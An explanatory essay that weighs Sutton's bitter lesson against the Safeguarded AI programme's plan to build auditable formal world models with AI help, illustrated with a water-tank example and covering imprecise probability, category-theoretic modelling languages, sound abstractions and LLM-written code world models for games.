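# Using scaled learning and search to build formal models that people can audit

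## The bitter lesson and the proposal to spend computation on formal models

The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that, over about seventy years of artificial intelligence research, general methods that use ever more computation have beaten systems into which researchers built their own knowledge of a subject. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error, and he won the 2024 Turing Award. Many AI researchers use his short essay as a guide to what is worth working on.

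The bitter lesson poses a problem for one approach to AI safety. Some researchers want to prove, before an AI system acts, that its actions will stay within agreed limits. Such a proof needs a formal model of the system's surroundings, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. People have usually written these models by hand from their own knowledge, which is the practice Sutton criticises. One response, developed in Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is to use computation to produce the models. AI systems would do most of the searching and drafting, people would read the result, and machines would check the proofs.

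### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observes that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers mostly work as if the amount available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to get better results, and it does help. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes theirs. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on methods that used the game's special structure. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

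Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Building knowledge into a system helps at first and pleases the researcher. Later this approach plateaus and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and learning means adjusting a system to data or experience. He singles out these two methods because they seem to him to keep improving however much computation is available.

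Sutton argues that using human knowledge and using computation tend to conflict in practice, though they don't have to. Time spent on one is time lost to the other, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method until it no longer scales well. His own examples of success still depend on human design. Modern vision networks dropped the hand-made edge detectors of earlier systems but kept convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, along with certain invariances. These are also human design choices, but they are much less specific than a theory of what a chair looks like.

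Sutton ends the essay by advising researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. He says designers should instead "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Good approximations are essential, but the methods should search for them, rather than the designers. He wants agents that can discover as people do, and he thinks that building in what people have already discovered only makes it harder to see how discovery works.

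### What Sutton has said since

Sutton's later remarks are less strict than the lesson in some places and stricter in others. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation instead of human input. He counts large language models as both a positive and a negative example, because they used enormous computation but relied on text that people wrote, and the internet is finite. The Decoder reported that in 2025 he and his former student David Silver called for AI that improves by acting in the world and learning from the feedback.

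Richard Sutton wants an agent that contains nothing specific to the world and forms its own abstractions while it runs. He described it at MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), and admitted that he could not show a large-scale example, because neural networks still cannot reliably keep learning without forgetting what they learned before.

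Sutton still counts a world model among the four basic parts of an agent. In the interview that the podcaster Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he called it a "transition model", the agent's belief about what will follow from its actions. He cares about who makes this model. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, said in the Sequoia podcast that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". An agent that makes its own model can correct it as soon as a prediction fails, instead of waiting for an engineer to notice the error.

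Sutton also distinguishes mathematics from the empirical world, and the Safeguarded AI proposal involves both. In a board game or the proof language Lean, the model is already known because the rules fix exactly what each move does. He told Patel that solving such problems resembles ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Search has done extremely well on mathematical problems, which include proving something about a formal model. But getting the model right is an empirical problem, and in Sutton's view the field has yet to show a system that learns a model and then plans with it.

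Patel put a similar proposal to Sutton, who framed the bitter lesson. He suggested that once AI systems can do research, the number of researchers will grow as fast as the supply of computation, so it might make sense to have millions of them work on hand-crafted, old-fashioned AI. Sutton doubted it. He pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by giving up human knowledge, and asked why one would bring in the expertise of other agents. But he also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said the next seventy years need not follow it. His view therefore leaves the question of machine-written models open.

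### A tank and a proof

A small example helps define the terms. An automatic controller regulates the water level in a tank. The level starts at 3. Each minute it rises by one with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. If the level reaches 0, the tank stays empty, and if it reaches 10, the tank overflows.

Those rules are a world model, a description of how a system's state changes over time and in response to actions. People use world models to predict what an action will lead to. Here the actions are the controller's, and a different controller would give different probabilities. The model is also formal, because each term has an exact mathematical meaning and claims about the model can be proved or refuted. A specification states exactly, in terms of the model, what must or must not happen. For the tank, suppose the specification is that the probability of an overflow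 is at most 1%. A verifier determines whether the system meets the specification within the model. The standard calculation for a random walk between two barriers gives an overflow probability of 7/1023, about 0.68%, so the tank meets the specification.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to reach a quantitative safety guarantee. They want the specification to cover what happens in the world as well as the AI system's outputs. For example, proving that a system's valve commands will not cause water to overflow requires a model that connects those commands to water levels.

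The rules could be replaced with an opaque model, such as a neural network that has learned from years of readings to produce realistic runs of the tank. An engineer could run it a thousand times and count about seven overflows. That would be decent evidence, but only an estimate, and no line in the network would state the 1/3 chance of a rise for her to check. The formal model does state it, and she should check where it came from, because if the true chance is 0.4, the same calculation gives an overflow probability of about 4.2%, four times what the specification allows. The original proof would still be valid for a chance of 1/3, but it would be useless for this tank.

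### The objection

Very little of the world can be described by a short list of rules, as the tank can. If experts try to write a model by hand for an AI system that manages a power grid or writes software, the bitter lesson predicts that the model will be respectable for a while, then stop improving while learned, opaque systems keep getting better. Eventually, the model meant to check the AI would capture far less about the world than the AI has learned. The problem is worse under Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" compared with the world itself.

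Handing the work to machines does not obviously help. In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter called an interpretable world model that predicts as well as the AI "totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The commenter gave the example of approving code, where the world model would have to tell harmless programs from ones that exploit a zero-day, a security hole that a program's makers do not yet know about. A model that could do this would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the system it is checking, while one that could not, and erred on the side of caution, would never let any code run.

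(There is also a separate view, on which the lesson concerns performance at tasks and leaves assurance alone: *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, for instance, takes it to show the fastest path to powerful systems, without showing that there is nothing to learn about how they work.)

### The reply from Safeguarded AI

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that set out the ARIA programme, argues that physical safety can only be specified relative to a model of the environment. Every later proof depends on that model, so teams of people must audit it, which they can only do if the modelling language is readable as well as precise. This much resembles the expert systems of the 1980s, but the thesis says that people cannot hard-code the language "as the pioneers of good old-fashioned AI imagined", and quotes the closing passage of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson",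 on meta-methods, as the reason.

Two design decisions follow. First, the programme should aim for a meta-ontology, a general framework in which people and machines can express many modelling languages, rather than an ontology, a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world and how they may relate. Dalrymple's examples of such languages include the framework of ordinary differential equations. Second, AI "copilots" at or near human level should write the models with human domain experts, who supervise. Dalrymple proposes that the copilots would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, pull mathematical models out of scientific papers, suggest repairs to inconsistent data, debate model components in threads that resemble code review, and conjecture whole models from data alone.

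Dalrymple had proposed using AI to write formal models before the programme began. In that earlier plan, which *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explains, language models close to general human ability would build a single formal model step by step from all human knowledge. The thesis proposes a narrower model that covers only the aspects of the world relevant to a given task. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which agents refine a predictive model through experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can work on.

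Dalrymple stretches the quotation somewhat. Sutton was writing about what to put inside an agent's mind, while Dalrymple applies the advice to an external language used to check the agent. Sutton's meta-methods are also procedures that search and learn, whereas a meta-ontology is a notation and can't discover anything by itself. Whether the proposal answers the bitter lesson therefore depends mostly on whether the copilots discover the content of the models. If they do, the proposal is in the spirit of Sutton's essay, but if they only write down what domain experts tell them, it repeats the expert-systems approach with better tools.

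### How much model, and how trustworthy

World models differ greatly in how much assurance they can support. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would bring if it worked. The tank versions in the right-hand column are added here for illustration.

| Level | What serves as the world model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller that did well on past data |
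| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The neural network that produces realistic runs |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models; people test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans made | A program that proposes many rules for the tank and should rate the engineers' own rule as likely |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | The 1/3 and 2/3 rule, after engineers have gone through every line |
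| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The rule, with a proof that it follows from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A requirement that assumes nothing about this tank |

A probabilistic causal model gives the probabilities of different outcomes and how those probabilities change if somebody intervenes, for example by closing a valve. Dalrymple targets levels 2 to 4 for the programme's work on machine-made models. Because he requires a human audit, the main focus is level 3.

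The levels seem to fall in a rather different order when ranked by how much easier they get as computation grows. The bitter lesson has had its successes at level 1, where more data and larger networks have produced better predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues think that fully hand-written models, which engineers already make for aircraft controllers, could sit near the top of the scale. But they concede that such models may never be accurate enough for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those cases they suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, whose steps can include chance. Machines would then do most of the work, and the programs may be readable by default because the language models learned from human-written code. Such a program could count as level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. They say its likely weakness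 is predictive accuracy.

They also answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model at all. The guarantee can account for the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tank model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given minute, an error rate most engineers would be happy with. Over an hour, that adds up to about 0.6%. Adding the 0.68% from the overflow calculation brings the total to nearly 1.3%, so the 1% guarantee no longer holds.

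Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI systems dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the proposal needs a model that people can read, and an AI that plans well may have its accurate model only in network weights that people can't read. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this for human behaviour, where they suspect a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy. They suggest leaving people's choices open in the model, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold whatever people do.

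The better defence is that the model can be small. A reply to the sceptical commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that the model doesn't have to be made by hand or predict as well as the AI. It has to predict only the variables in the specification, across the range of actions the AI may take. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without a theory of its users, and engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The sceptic answered that safety variables can depend on practically anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything.

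Both are right about some specifications. "The AI never communicates outside this channel" requires a model of some hardware and software, while "The AI never manipulates anyone" requires a model of people.

The model can also be vague, as long as it never understates the risk. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee needs accuracy more than exactness. For example, a model that claims only that a temperature stays below 50 can be correct. In the tank example, the model could claim only that the chance of a rise never exceeds 1/3, and let that chance vary from minute to minute in any way within that limit. The overflow probability would still be at most 7/1023, and the engineers would have a much weaker claim to defend. Critics doubt that this works outside well-understood domains. A commenter on Ammann's post who had attended the workshop behind the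 original paper called the claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible "risible", and another asked what such a bound would look like for human psychology. The second objection is the more damaging for now, because a bound loose enough to be true of people may well be too loose to show that any action is safe.

### A test drawn from the essay

Sutton's text is specific enough to provide a three-question test for any part of such a system, whether the language, the model or the proof.

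1. Do search and learning find the content? Sutton accepts approximations to the world's complexity, but wants methods to look for them in place of researchers.
2. Is what people build in general? He allows meta-methods, and does not object to convolution. He rejects simple theories of particular things, however sensible they seem.
3. Do the results keep improving with computation? The failure he describes is a plateau, and he prizes search and learning because they continue to scale when the available computation becomes very great.

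Suppose a program reads a log of 10,000 minutes from the tank and searches for a rule that fits. It finds the probability of 1/3 without help, so the model's content comes from learning. States and transition probabilities are a general notation that could also describe a queue or an epidemic, unlike a language whose basic words include "tank" and "valve". More computation helps in some ways but not others. A faster computer can try more elaborate rules, such as ones that include the weather or the hour of the day. But 10,000 minutes of data determine the probability only to within about half a percentage point (one standard error), and halving that error takes a log four times as long, however fast the computer is. Sutton makes the same complaint about language models when he says they will run out of internet.

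Some content can only come from people. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that Sutton's analogy with games, where information is freely available, does not hold for language, because much of what a language model has to capture is human knowledge. Much of what a safety model must contain, including what counts as harm, also has to come from people. Whether search found the content will therefore usually be a matter of degree.

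Safety methods especially need to improve with computation, because if AI systems grow more capable as computation grows, a safety method that does not improve will eventually fall behind them. Some alignment researchers conclude that solutions to AI safety should also scale with compute, a corollary called the "sweet lesson". This changes the role of theorists, who ask what a procedure would converge to with unlimited computation and data, and whether that limit is safe. Experimenters then find out how close a real system comes to that limit.

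Dalrymple and colleagues claim this property for some of their ways of learning a world model. With a larger network, longer training, or more samples, the estimated probabilities of the competing models should approach the correct ones. But the result is limited by the set of models considered. If the tank has a leak and the language cannot describe leaks, even unlimited computation will only find the best available model of a tank that does not leak.

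## The modelling language that people still have to design

Search can only find models that the modelling language can express, so the language has to be settled before the search starts. In the Safeguarded AI plan, people design it. In a 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked mathematicians to work towards a single, roughly dissertation-length definition of the language, and listed more than twenty kinds of system that it might have to describe.

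### What the language must supply

A world model needs a state space, the set of all conditions the system can be in. For the tank, that has so far been the whole numbers from 0 to 10. A real water level can take any value in between, and some systems need infinitely many numbers to describe a single state, such as the temperature at every point in a room. Dalrymple's first thesis therefore requires only that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact (roughly, closed and bounded) pieces covers it. The entire number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it.

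The rule for the tank's dynamics runs forwards, from this minute's level to the next. Dalrymple wants dynamics to include any rule that lets people deduce something about one part of a system's history from information about another part. For example, conservation of water lets anyone who knows the inflow between noon and one o'clock, and the level at both times, work out how much water left through the drain.

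The language must also let people build large models out of small ones, and the call requires several ways to do this. A tank model can switch between modes, such as a clear drain and a blocked one, each with its own chance of the level rising. The models of two tanks that share a pipe run side by side and must have the same value for the flow through it. A controller's output can set a number in the tank's model.

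That controller may be a neural network. This poses no mathematical difficulty, since a network is a continuous function, but networks are very large. The call is for a language that can handle one with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces. For example, a toy controller for the tank might keep the drain shut until the level reaches 6, then open it in proportion to the level. This function has two pieces, and a verifier can check each separately.

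Finally, specifications can be more demanding than a limit on overflows. The first thesis gives the example of limiting the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the tank, this would be the probability of an overflow that would not have happened with the controller switched off. We can't determine this from past readings, because they record what happened with the controller either on or off, but not both. A model can simulate both cases with the same random events.

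The call also puts more weight on how short a description is than on how easy it is to compute with. This is a rather Sutton-like choice, because computers will get faster but the people who audit the models won't.

### When the chance itself is unknown

In the vaguer version of the tank model, the chance of a rise can be anything from 0 to 1/3 and may differ from minute to minute. This is called nondeterminism, because the model allows a choice of values without assigning probabilities to them.

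The tank now has one overflow probability for each way the open choices could go, and the call's standard is that the risk must stay within the limit for all of them. A verifier therefore looks for the worst case, as if an opponent who can see the water level were picking the chance each minute. If the chance is always 1/3, the probability of an eventual overflow from level *x* is (2ˣ − 1)/1023, which grows with *x*. A higher level always helps the opponent, so the best strategy is to pick 1/3 every minute. Starting from level 3, the worst-case probability is again 7/1023, or about 1 in 146.

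An analyst might replace the unknown chance with an average by assuming that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, with a fresh draw each minute. The average chance of a rise is then 1/6, and the overflow probability drops by a factor of more than 500, to about 1 in 79,000, although the analyst has learned nothing about the tank to justify the change. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, likewise point out that replacing an open choice with a fair coin can make the answer arbitrarily low, with no bound on the error. In their example, a vehicle crosses a runway as a plane comes in to land. The vehicle may go fast or slow at each step, and an imperfect sensor reports it before the runway, then on it, then past it. Their program computes a worst-case probability of about 3.6% that the vehicle is still on the runway.

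Dalrymple gives a more basic reason for keeping nondeterminism. Some sets of possibilities come with no probabilities at all, or even a natural sense in which their members are equally likely, so somebody would have to make the numbers up. (He also lists a third kind of uncertainty, partiality, for processes that may never produce an answer, such as a sensor that stops replying.)

Combining open choices with probabilities is surprisingly hard. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show why with a small example, adapted here to tanks. A fair coin decides which of two tanks receives ten litres of water. If that tank's drain is open, the water runs out. Nobody knows how the drains are set. If one lever works both drains, the expected difference between the tanks is zero, because either the water drains away or each tank is equally likely to gain it. If each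 drain has its own lever, the expected difference could be anywhere from −5 to 5 litres. A model that only marks both drain settings "unknown" doesn't specify which situation it describes. Under the usual mathematics, which represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, the order in which people combine the parts can even change the answer. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming every open choice. Choices with the same name always go the same way, while choices with different names are independent.

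Liell-Cock and Staton later built a small working language on this idea. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, where each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program computes a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 that both moves succeed. The exact method tries every combination of extreme values, which is four combinations for this robot but over a million for a model with twenty unknowns. A faster method gives bounds that still contain the exact range but are usually wider.

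Once a model takes observations into account, the worst choice for one part may not be the worst for the whole. In one of Gürtler and Kaminski's examples, an option raises the probability of an outcome from 1/20 to 1/2 within its own part of the program, but lowers it from about 0.72 to 0.67 for the whole program. So a verifier can't always find the worst case of a large model by combining the worst cases of its parts.

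### One framework for many languages

An ontology of tanks, pipes and valves would work well for modelling a waterworks, but it would not cover the tanker drivers' shifts. A meta-ontology provides only a grammar, which its users apply to specify what the world contains.

Many such grammars already exist, each good at something different. A differential equation suits the tank's level, which changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, all divided by the area of the floor. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and events that move them. It suits the deliveries, since unloading can start only when a lorry, a driver and a hose are free, and they become free again when unloading ends. A hybrid automaton switches between modes that each have their own equation, so it suits a drain that stays shut until the water reaches level 8 and then opens.

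The programme aims for one framework that supports all of these, so that one model can include the deliveries, the water and the drain, and one proof can cover all three. The first thesis gives larger examples, such as a lockdown that changes demand on a power grid. Ammann's second thesis for the programme (2026) adds that committing to any one existing language would limit what people could use the tools for.

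The theorists chose category theory for this, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. It largely ignores what the objects are made of, which makes it useful for joining modelling traditions that share no basic notions.

In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) observe that researchers don't agree on what a system is, and argue that they don't need to. Researchers in each tradition can give their own answers to the same questions, such as what a system's interface with its surroundings is, how interfaces connect, and when one system counts as a simplified version of another. Any theorem that follows from certain laws then holds for every tradition whose answers obey those laws. The framework covers differential equations and Markov decision processes (models in which actions have uncertain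 results), which connect when one system's output becomes another's input. It also covers Petri nets, which connect when people glue them together at shared places. "Double" refers to the framework's two sorts of arrow, one for connecting systems and one for comparing them. According to Libkind and Myers, the two standard approaches did not cover comparisons, and several extensions of them could compare only systems with identical interfaces.

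The framework is unfinished, and nondeterminism is one of the harder parts. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) describes its own method as "a less ambitious solution", in which the rules for updating a system stay deterministic and an extra parameter represents the uncertainty.

Ammann's thesis compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model, which the computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, and to SQL, the database language that grew out of it. The relational model provides only tables, rows and a few operations on them, and each business decides what its own tables contain, such as customers or invoices. Because every relational database shares that structure, one query language works for all of them. The programme aims for something similar for uncertain knowledge about systems made of parts, with AI agents as the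 heaviest users. A database can already reject a row that breaks its rules, such as an order from a customer who doesn't exist. In the planned system, it could also reject a claim about a model if the claim has no valid proof.

### Simplifying a model without hiding a danger

A model of an entire waterworks might be too long for anyone to audit, so people will want to check a simpler one. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if it allows everything that the detailed model allows.

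To make this exact, let *D*(*s*) be the set of probability distributions that the detailed model allows for the next state when the current state is *s*. Let *g* assign each detailed state to a state of the simpler model, and let *A*(*a*) be the set of distributions that the simpler model allows from its state *a*. Write *g*(*D*(*s*)) for the distributions in *D*(*s*) after adding up the probabilities of all the states that *g* lumps together. The abstraction is sound if

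*g*(*D*(*s*)) ⊆ *A*(*g*(*s*)) for every state *s*.

If this holds at every step, it holds for whole histories. As long as *g* doesn't lump overflows together with safe states, the worst-case risk in the simpler model is at least as high as the true risk. The detailed model therefore meets any risk limit that the simpler model meets. This makes precise a requirement in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of Guaranteed Safe AI, that a world model should err on the side of including too many possible effects.

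The open-chance tank is already a sound abstraction of the original one, because it keeps every level separate and allows any chance up to 1/3, including the original 1/3. Its worst-case risk here is no higher than the original risk.

Now suppose an engineer simplifies the levels instead, into low (0 to 4), high (5 to 9) and full (10). From level 9 the tank fills up with probability 1/3, from levels 6 to 8 it is sure to stay high, and from level 5 it drops to low with probability 2/3. The simpler model merges these levels, so it has to allow all three behaviours whenever the tank is high. In practice, nondeterminism often arises this way, when a modeller knows the probabilities but discards the detail they depend on. The model is sound, and it correctly rules out a jump from low to full in one minute. But in its worst case, the tank always behaves as if it were at the top of its band and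 is certain to overflow eventually, so the model's upper bound on the overflow probability is an uninformative 100%.

A check that uses a sound abstraction can raise false alarms, but it can't miss a real violation. Finding an abstraction that is both short and informative is hard, but the problem suits search because a machine can propose millions of groupings and test each against the formula.

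### Joining up stable systems

Capucci and Myers (2026) give a complete result from this line of work in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. They wanted to prove properties of a large system by checking its parts one at a time. For example, ten tanks with eleven levels each have 110 levels to check if they are checked separately, but about 26 billion combinations if they are checked together.

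Their method gives each part an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower one. If the upper tank receives at most five litres a minute, it never overflows and releases at most four. The lower tank never overflows if it receives at most four. The upper tank's guarantee satisfies the lower tank's assumption, so neither tank overflows if the upper one receives at most five litres a minute.

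Capucci and Myers prove two rules for a broad class of systems. A whole system has a certificate if every part has one and the guarantees cover the assumptions wherever the parts connect. A detailed system has a certificate if it maps onto a simplified system that has one, in a way that respects the dynamics.

They then extend the rules to the stability of differential equations. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of stored energy. It is zero only at the resting point, and if it keeps shrinking, the system must be settling down. Let *x* be the gap between the upper tank's level and its target, let *a* be a disturbance in the inflow, and suppose that d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *a*. For the function *x*²,

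d(*x*²)/d*t* = −2*x*² + 2*ax* ≤ −*x*² + *a*².

The function shrinks whenever the gap is larger than the disturbance. Now let *y* be the lower tank's gap, with d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *cx*, where *c* says how strongly the upper tank's gap disturbs the lower one. The same calculation gives d(*y*²)/d*t* ≤ −*y*² + *c*²*x*², and adding the two lines gives

d(*x*² + *y*²)/d*t* ≤ −(1 − *c*²)*x*² − *y*² + *a*².

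If *c* is 1/2, the connection uses up a quarter of the upper tank's shrinkage and leaves enough for the sum to certify the pair. Capucci and Myers generalize this into a condition that connecting the parts must leave enough "slack". They also require the assumption about outside inputs to depend only on those inputs, not on the system's state. Under these conditions the combined system is stable, meaning that if it starts near its resting point, it stays near and returns there, except for an error limited by the size of the disturbance. The proof assumes that the equations are smooth enough, that the resting point is known, and that somebody has already found a suitable function for each part.

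Finding those functions can take work. If *c* is 2, the sum above fails, even though the two tanks are still stable. The function 8*x*² + *y*² works, because its rate of change is at most −4*x*² − *y*² + 8*a*². The theorem explains why a large enough weight on the upper tank helps, but it does not give the value 8. A computer could find that number by search, and the same division of labour would apply to systems far too large for anyone to find the weights by guessing.

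The result is modest so far. Control theorists already knew that a chain of stable systems is stable, and Capucci and Myers cite earlier work by Eduardo Sontag for it. They contribute an algebra that treats such chains much like finite machines and Markov processes. But the stability case did not fit their general construction, so they had to build it separately. They leave practical software to future work, along with the certificates needed for more general claims about random systems.

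### Whether the language repeats the old mistake

Sutton warned against building in simple ways to think about the world, and a critic could fairly describe category theory as a very general example. It also rests on an assumption about the world. Libkind and Myers list, as one of their basic ideas, that only what happens at a system's interface matters to its surroundings. If the pump on one tank shakes the floor and upsets the sensor on the next tank, the two tanks interact, but not through any interface in the model. An engineer can add an interface for vibration, but only after thinking of it.

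The usual reply is that a language constrains the form of a model but not its content. Python has functions and loops but no theory of chairs, and people still use SQL even though what they store with it has changed many times. An engineer who distrusts the interfaces can put both tanks and the floor in one box and describe them together. Sutton himself accepts convolution, which is arguably a stronger assumption than anything here.

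This reply is mostly right, but it understates how much the form of the language affects a search. A search that favours short models will favour whatever the language can express briefly. If separate boxes are easy to write and shaking floors are awkward, the search will tend to find models in which the world is made of separate boxes.

The more practical objection is that language models already write formal models in Python, in Lean and in TLA+, a language for describing the steps a computer system may take. They have learned from enormous amounts of existing code, while a new language starts with almost none, which is a serious handicap on Sutton's view of what scales. But each of the older languages lacks something. An ordinary Python simulation needs a number for the tank's chance of a rise before it can run, TLA+ handles open choices well but has no built-in probabilities, and Lean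 can express all of this only after somebody has written the definitions.

But people can add what is missing to an existing language. Liell-Cock and Staton's language is a library of about 1,200 lines in Haskell, an existing programming language, and Haskell's own checks reject a program that uses the same name for two unknowns in one sequence of steps. The mathematics might well reach language models as a library for a language they can already write. The insight would still be human, because two researchers worked out that unknowns need names. It is an open question whether a language model writing plain Python would distinguish one lever from two.

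An experiment could settle much of this. The same AI system, with the same computing budget, would model the same set of real systems twice, once in the new framework and once in Python, Lean or TLA+ with any libraries it chose. Researchers would compare how well the models predict new data, how many specifications the system proves, how many planted errors human reviewers find in an hour, and how much of a proof has to be redone after a small change. They would then repeat the experiment with a stronger AI system. If the framework's advantage shrank as the AI improved, the framework would look like the hand-built knowledge in Sutton's examples. If the advantage held or grew, the comparison with SQL would start to look reasonable. Neither thesis reports an experiment like this, and the second calls the choice of category theory a bet.

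## Learning a world model as a readable program

Language models already write good Python, so the simplest way to get a readable world model may be to have one write a simulator and test it against records of the real system. The resulting executable program is called a code world model. Most experiments so far use games, because researchers know a game's true rules and can find exactly where a learned program departs from them.

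### Propose, test and repair

The loop starts with a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A language model reads some of the log, usually along with a written description of the rules, and writes a simulator. For the tank with a fixed controller, a first draft might be:

```python
def next_level(level, rises):
    return level + 1 if rises else level - 1
```

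The program receives its randomness as an input, `rises`, which a second function sets to true with probability 1/3. If the program sampled this value itself, its output would often differ from the log even when its rules were right.

A test program then runs the draft on the log. The draft passes whenever the tank was partly full and fails whenever it was empty, because an empty tank stays at 0 and the draft moves it to 1 or −1. The failed cases go back to the language model, which adds two lines:

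```python
def next_level(level, rises):
    if level == 0 or level == 10:
        return level
    return level + 1 if rises else level - 1
```

The usual score for a program *m* is its transition accuracy:

accuracy(*m*) = (number of recorded transitions with *m*(*s*, *a*) = *s*′) / (number of recorded transitions),

where *m*(*s*, *a*) is the next state that the program computes from state *s* and action *a*, and *s*′ is the one in the log. The loop ends when a draft scores 100% or the budget of language-model calls runs out. A planner then takes the best draft and tries out sequences of actions in it before acting in the real system.

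A repair can break something that worked, so it helps to keep the older drafts and branch from them. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, choose which draft to improve by Thompson sampling. The computer draws a random number for each draft, and the draft with the highest number gets the next repair. The numbers come from the distribution

Beta(1 + *Ch*, 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *n*),

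where *h* is the share of tests that the draft passes, *n* is the number of repairs already tried on it, and *C*, which they set to 5, controls how much the score counts. (Their appendix prints the second parameter as 1 + (1 − *C*)*h*, which is negative for any draft that passes more than a quarter of its tests. The form above, from the earlier REx method that they follow, is presumably what they meant.) A draft that passes 90% of its tests starts with an average draw of 0.79, against 0.50 for one that passes half. After five repairs that lead nowhere, the better draft's average falls to 0.46, and the weaker one becomes the likelier choice.

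The loop dates from 2024. Tang and colleagues' WorldCoder kept its drafts in a tree of this kind, and Dainese and colleagues' GIF-MCTS used another tree search to find the program. Both methods assumed a world without chance or hidden information.

### Ten games

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped both assumptions. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators for ten two-player games from the text of the rules and five recorded games of random play. They invented four of the games (starred below) so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. They measured accuracy on 10,000 transitions from new games.

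They chose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that simulates many continuations and runs more of them on moves that have gone well so far. It did 1,000 simulations before each move. The opponents were Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly, the same planner using the game's true code, and a player that moved at random. The last column gives results against Gemini in 100 games going first and 100 going second.

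| Game | Hidden information | Accuracy on new transitions | Average language-model calls | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro (first; second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 100% | 2 | 5 wins, 95 draws; 100 draws |
| Connect Four | No | 100% | 2 | 100 wins; 100 wins |
| Backgammon | No | 99.9% | 17 | 100 wins; 100 wins |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe* | No | 100% | 2 | 89 wins, 10 losses; 93 wins, 7 losses |
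| Generalized chess* | No | 100% | 5 | 100 wins; 100 wins |
| Quadranto* | Yes | 100% | 6 | 91 wins, 8 losses; 75 wins, 18 losses |
| Hand of War* | Yes | 98% | 144 | 35 wins, 56 losses; 33 wins, 62 losses |
| Bargaining | Yes | 98% | 23 | average payoff 8.9 to 3.3; 8.8 to 4.7 |
| Leduc poker | Yes | 99.8% | 4 | average gain −0.03; +1.55 |
| Gin rummy | Yes | 75% | 500 | average gain +121; +123 |

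Forfeits account for many of these wins. The referee does not list the legal moves, and a player that tries an illegal one loses at once. Gemini lost every backgammon game and nearly every chess game this way. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play, because Gemini rarely forfeited those games and still lost most of them.

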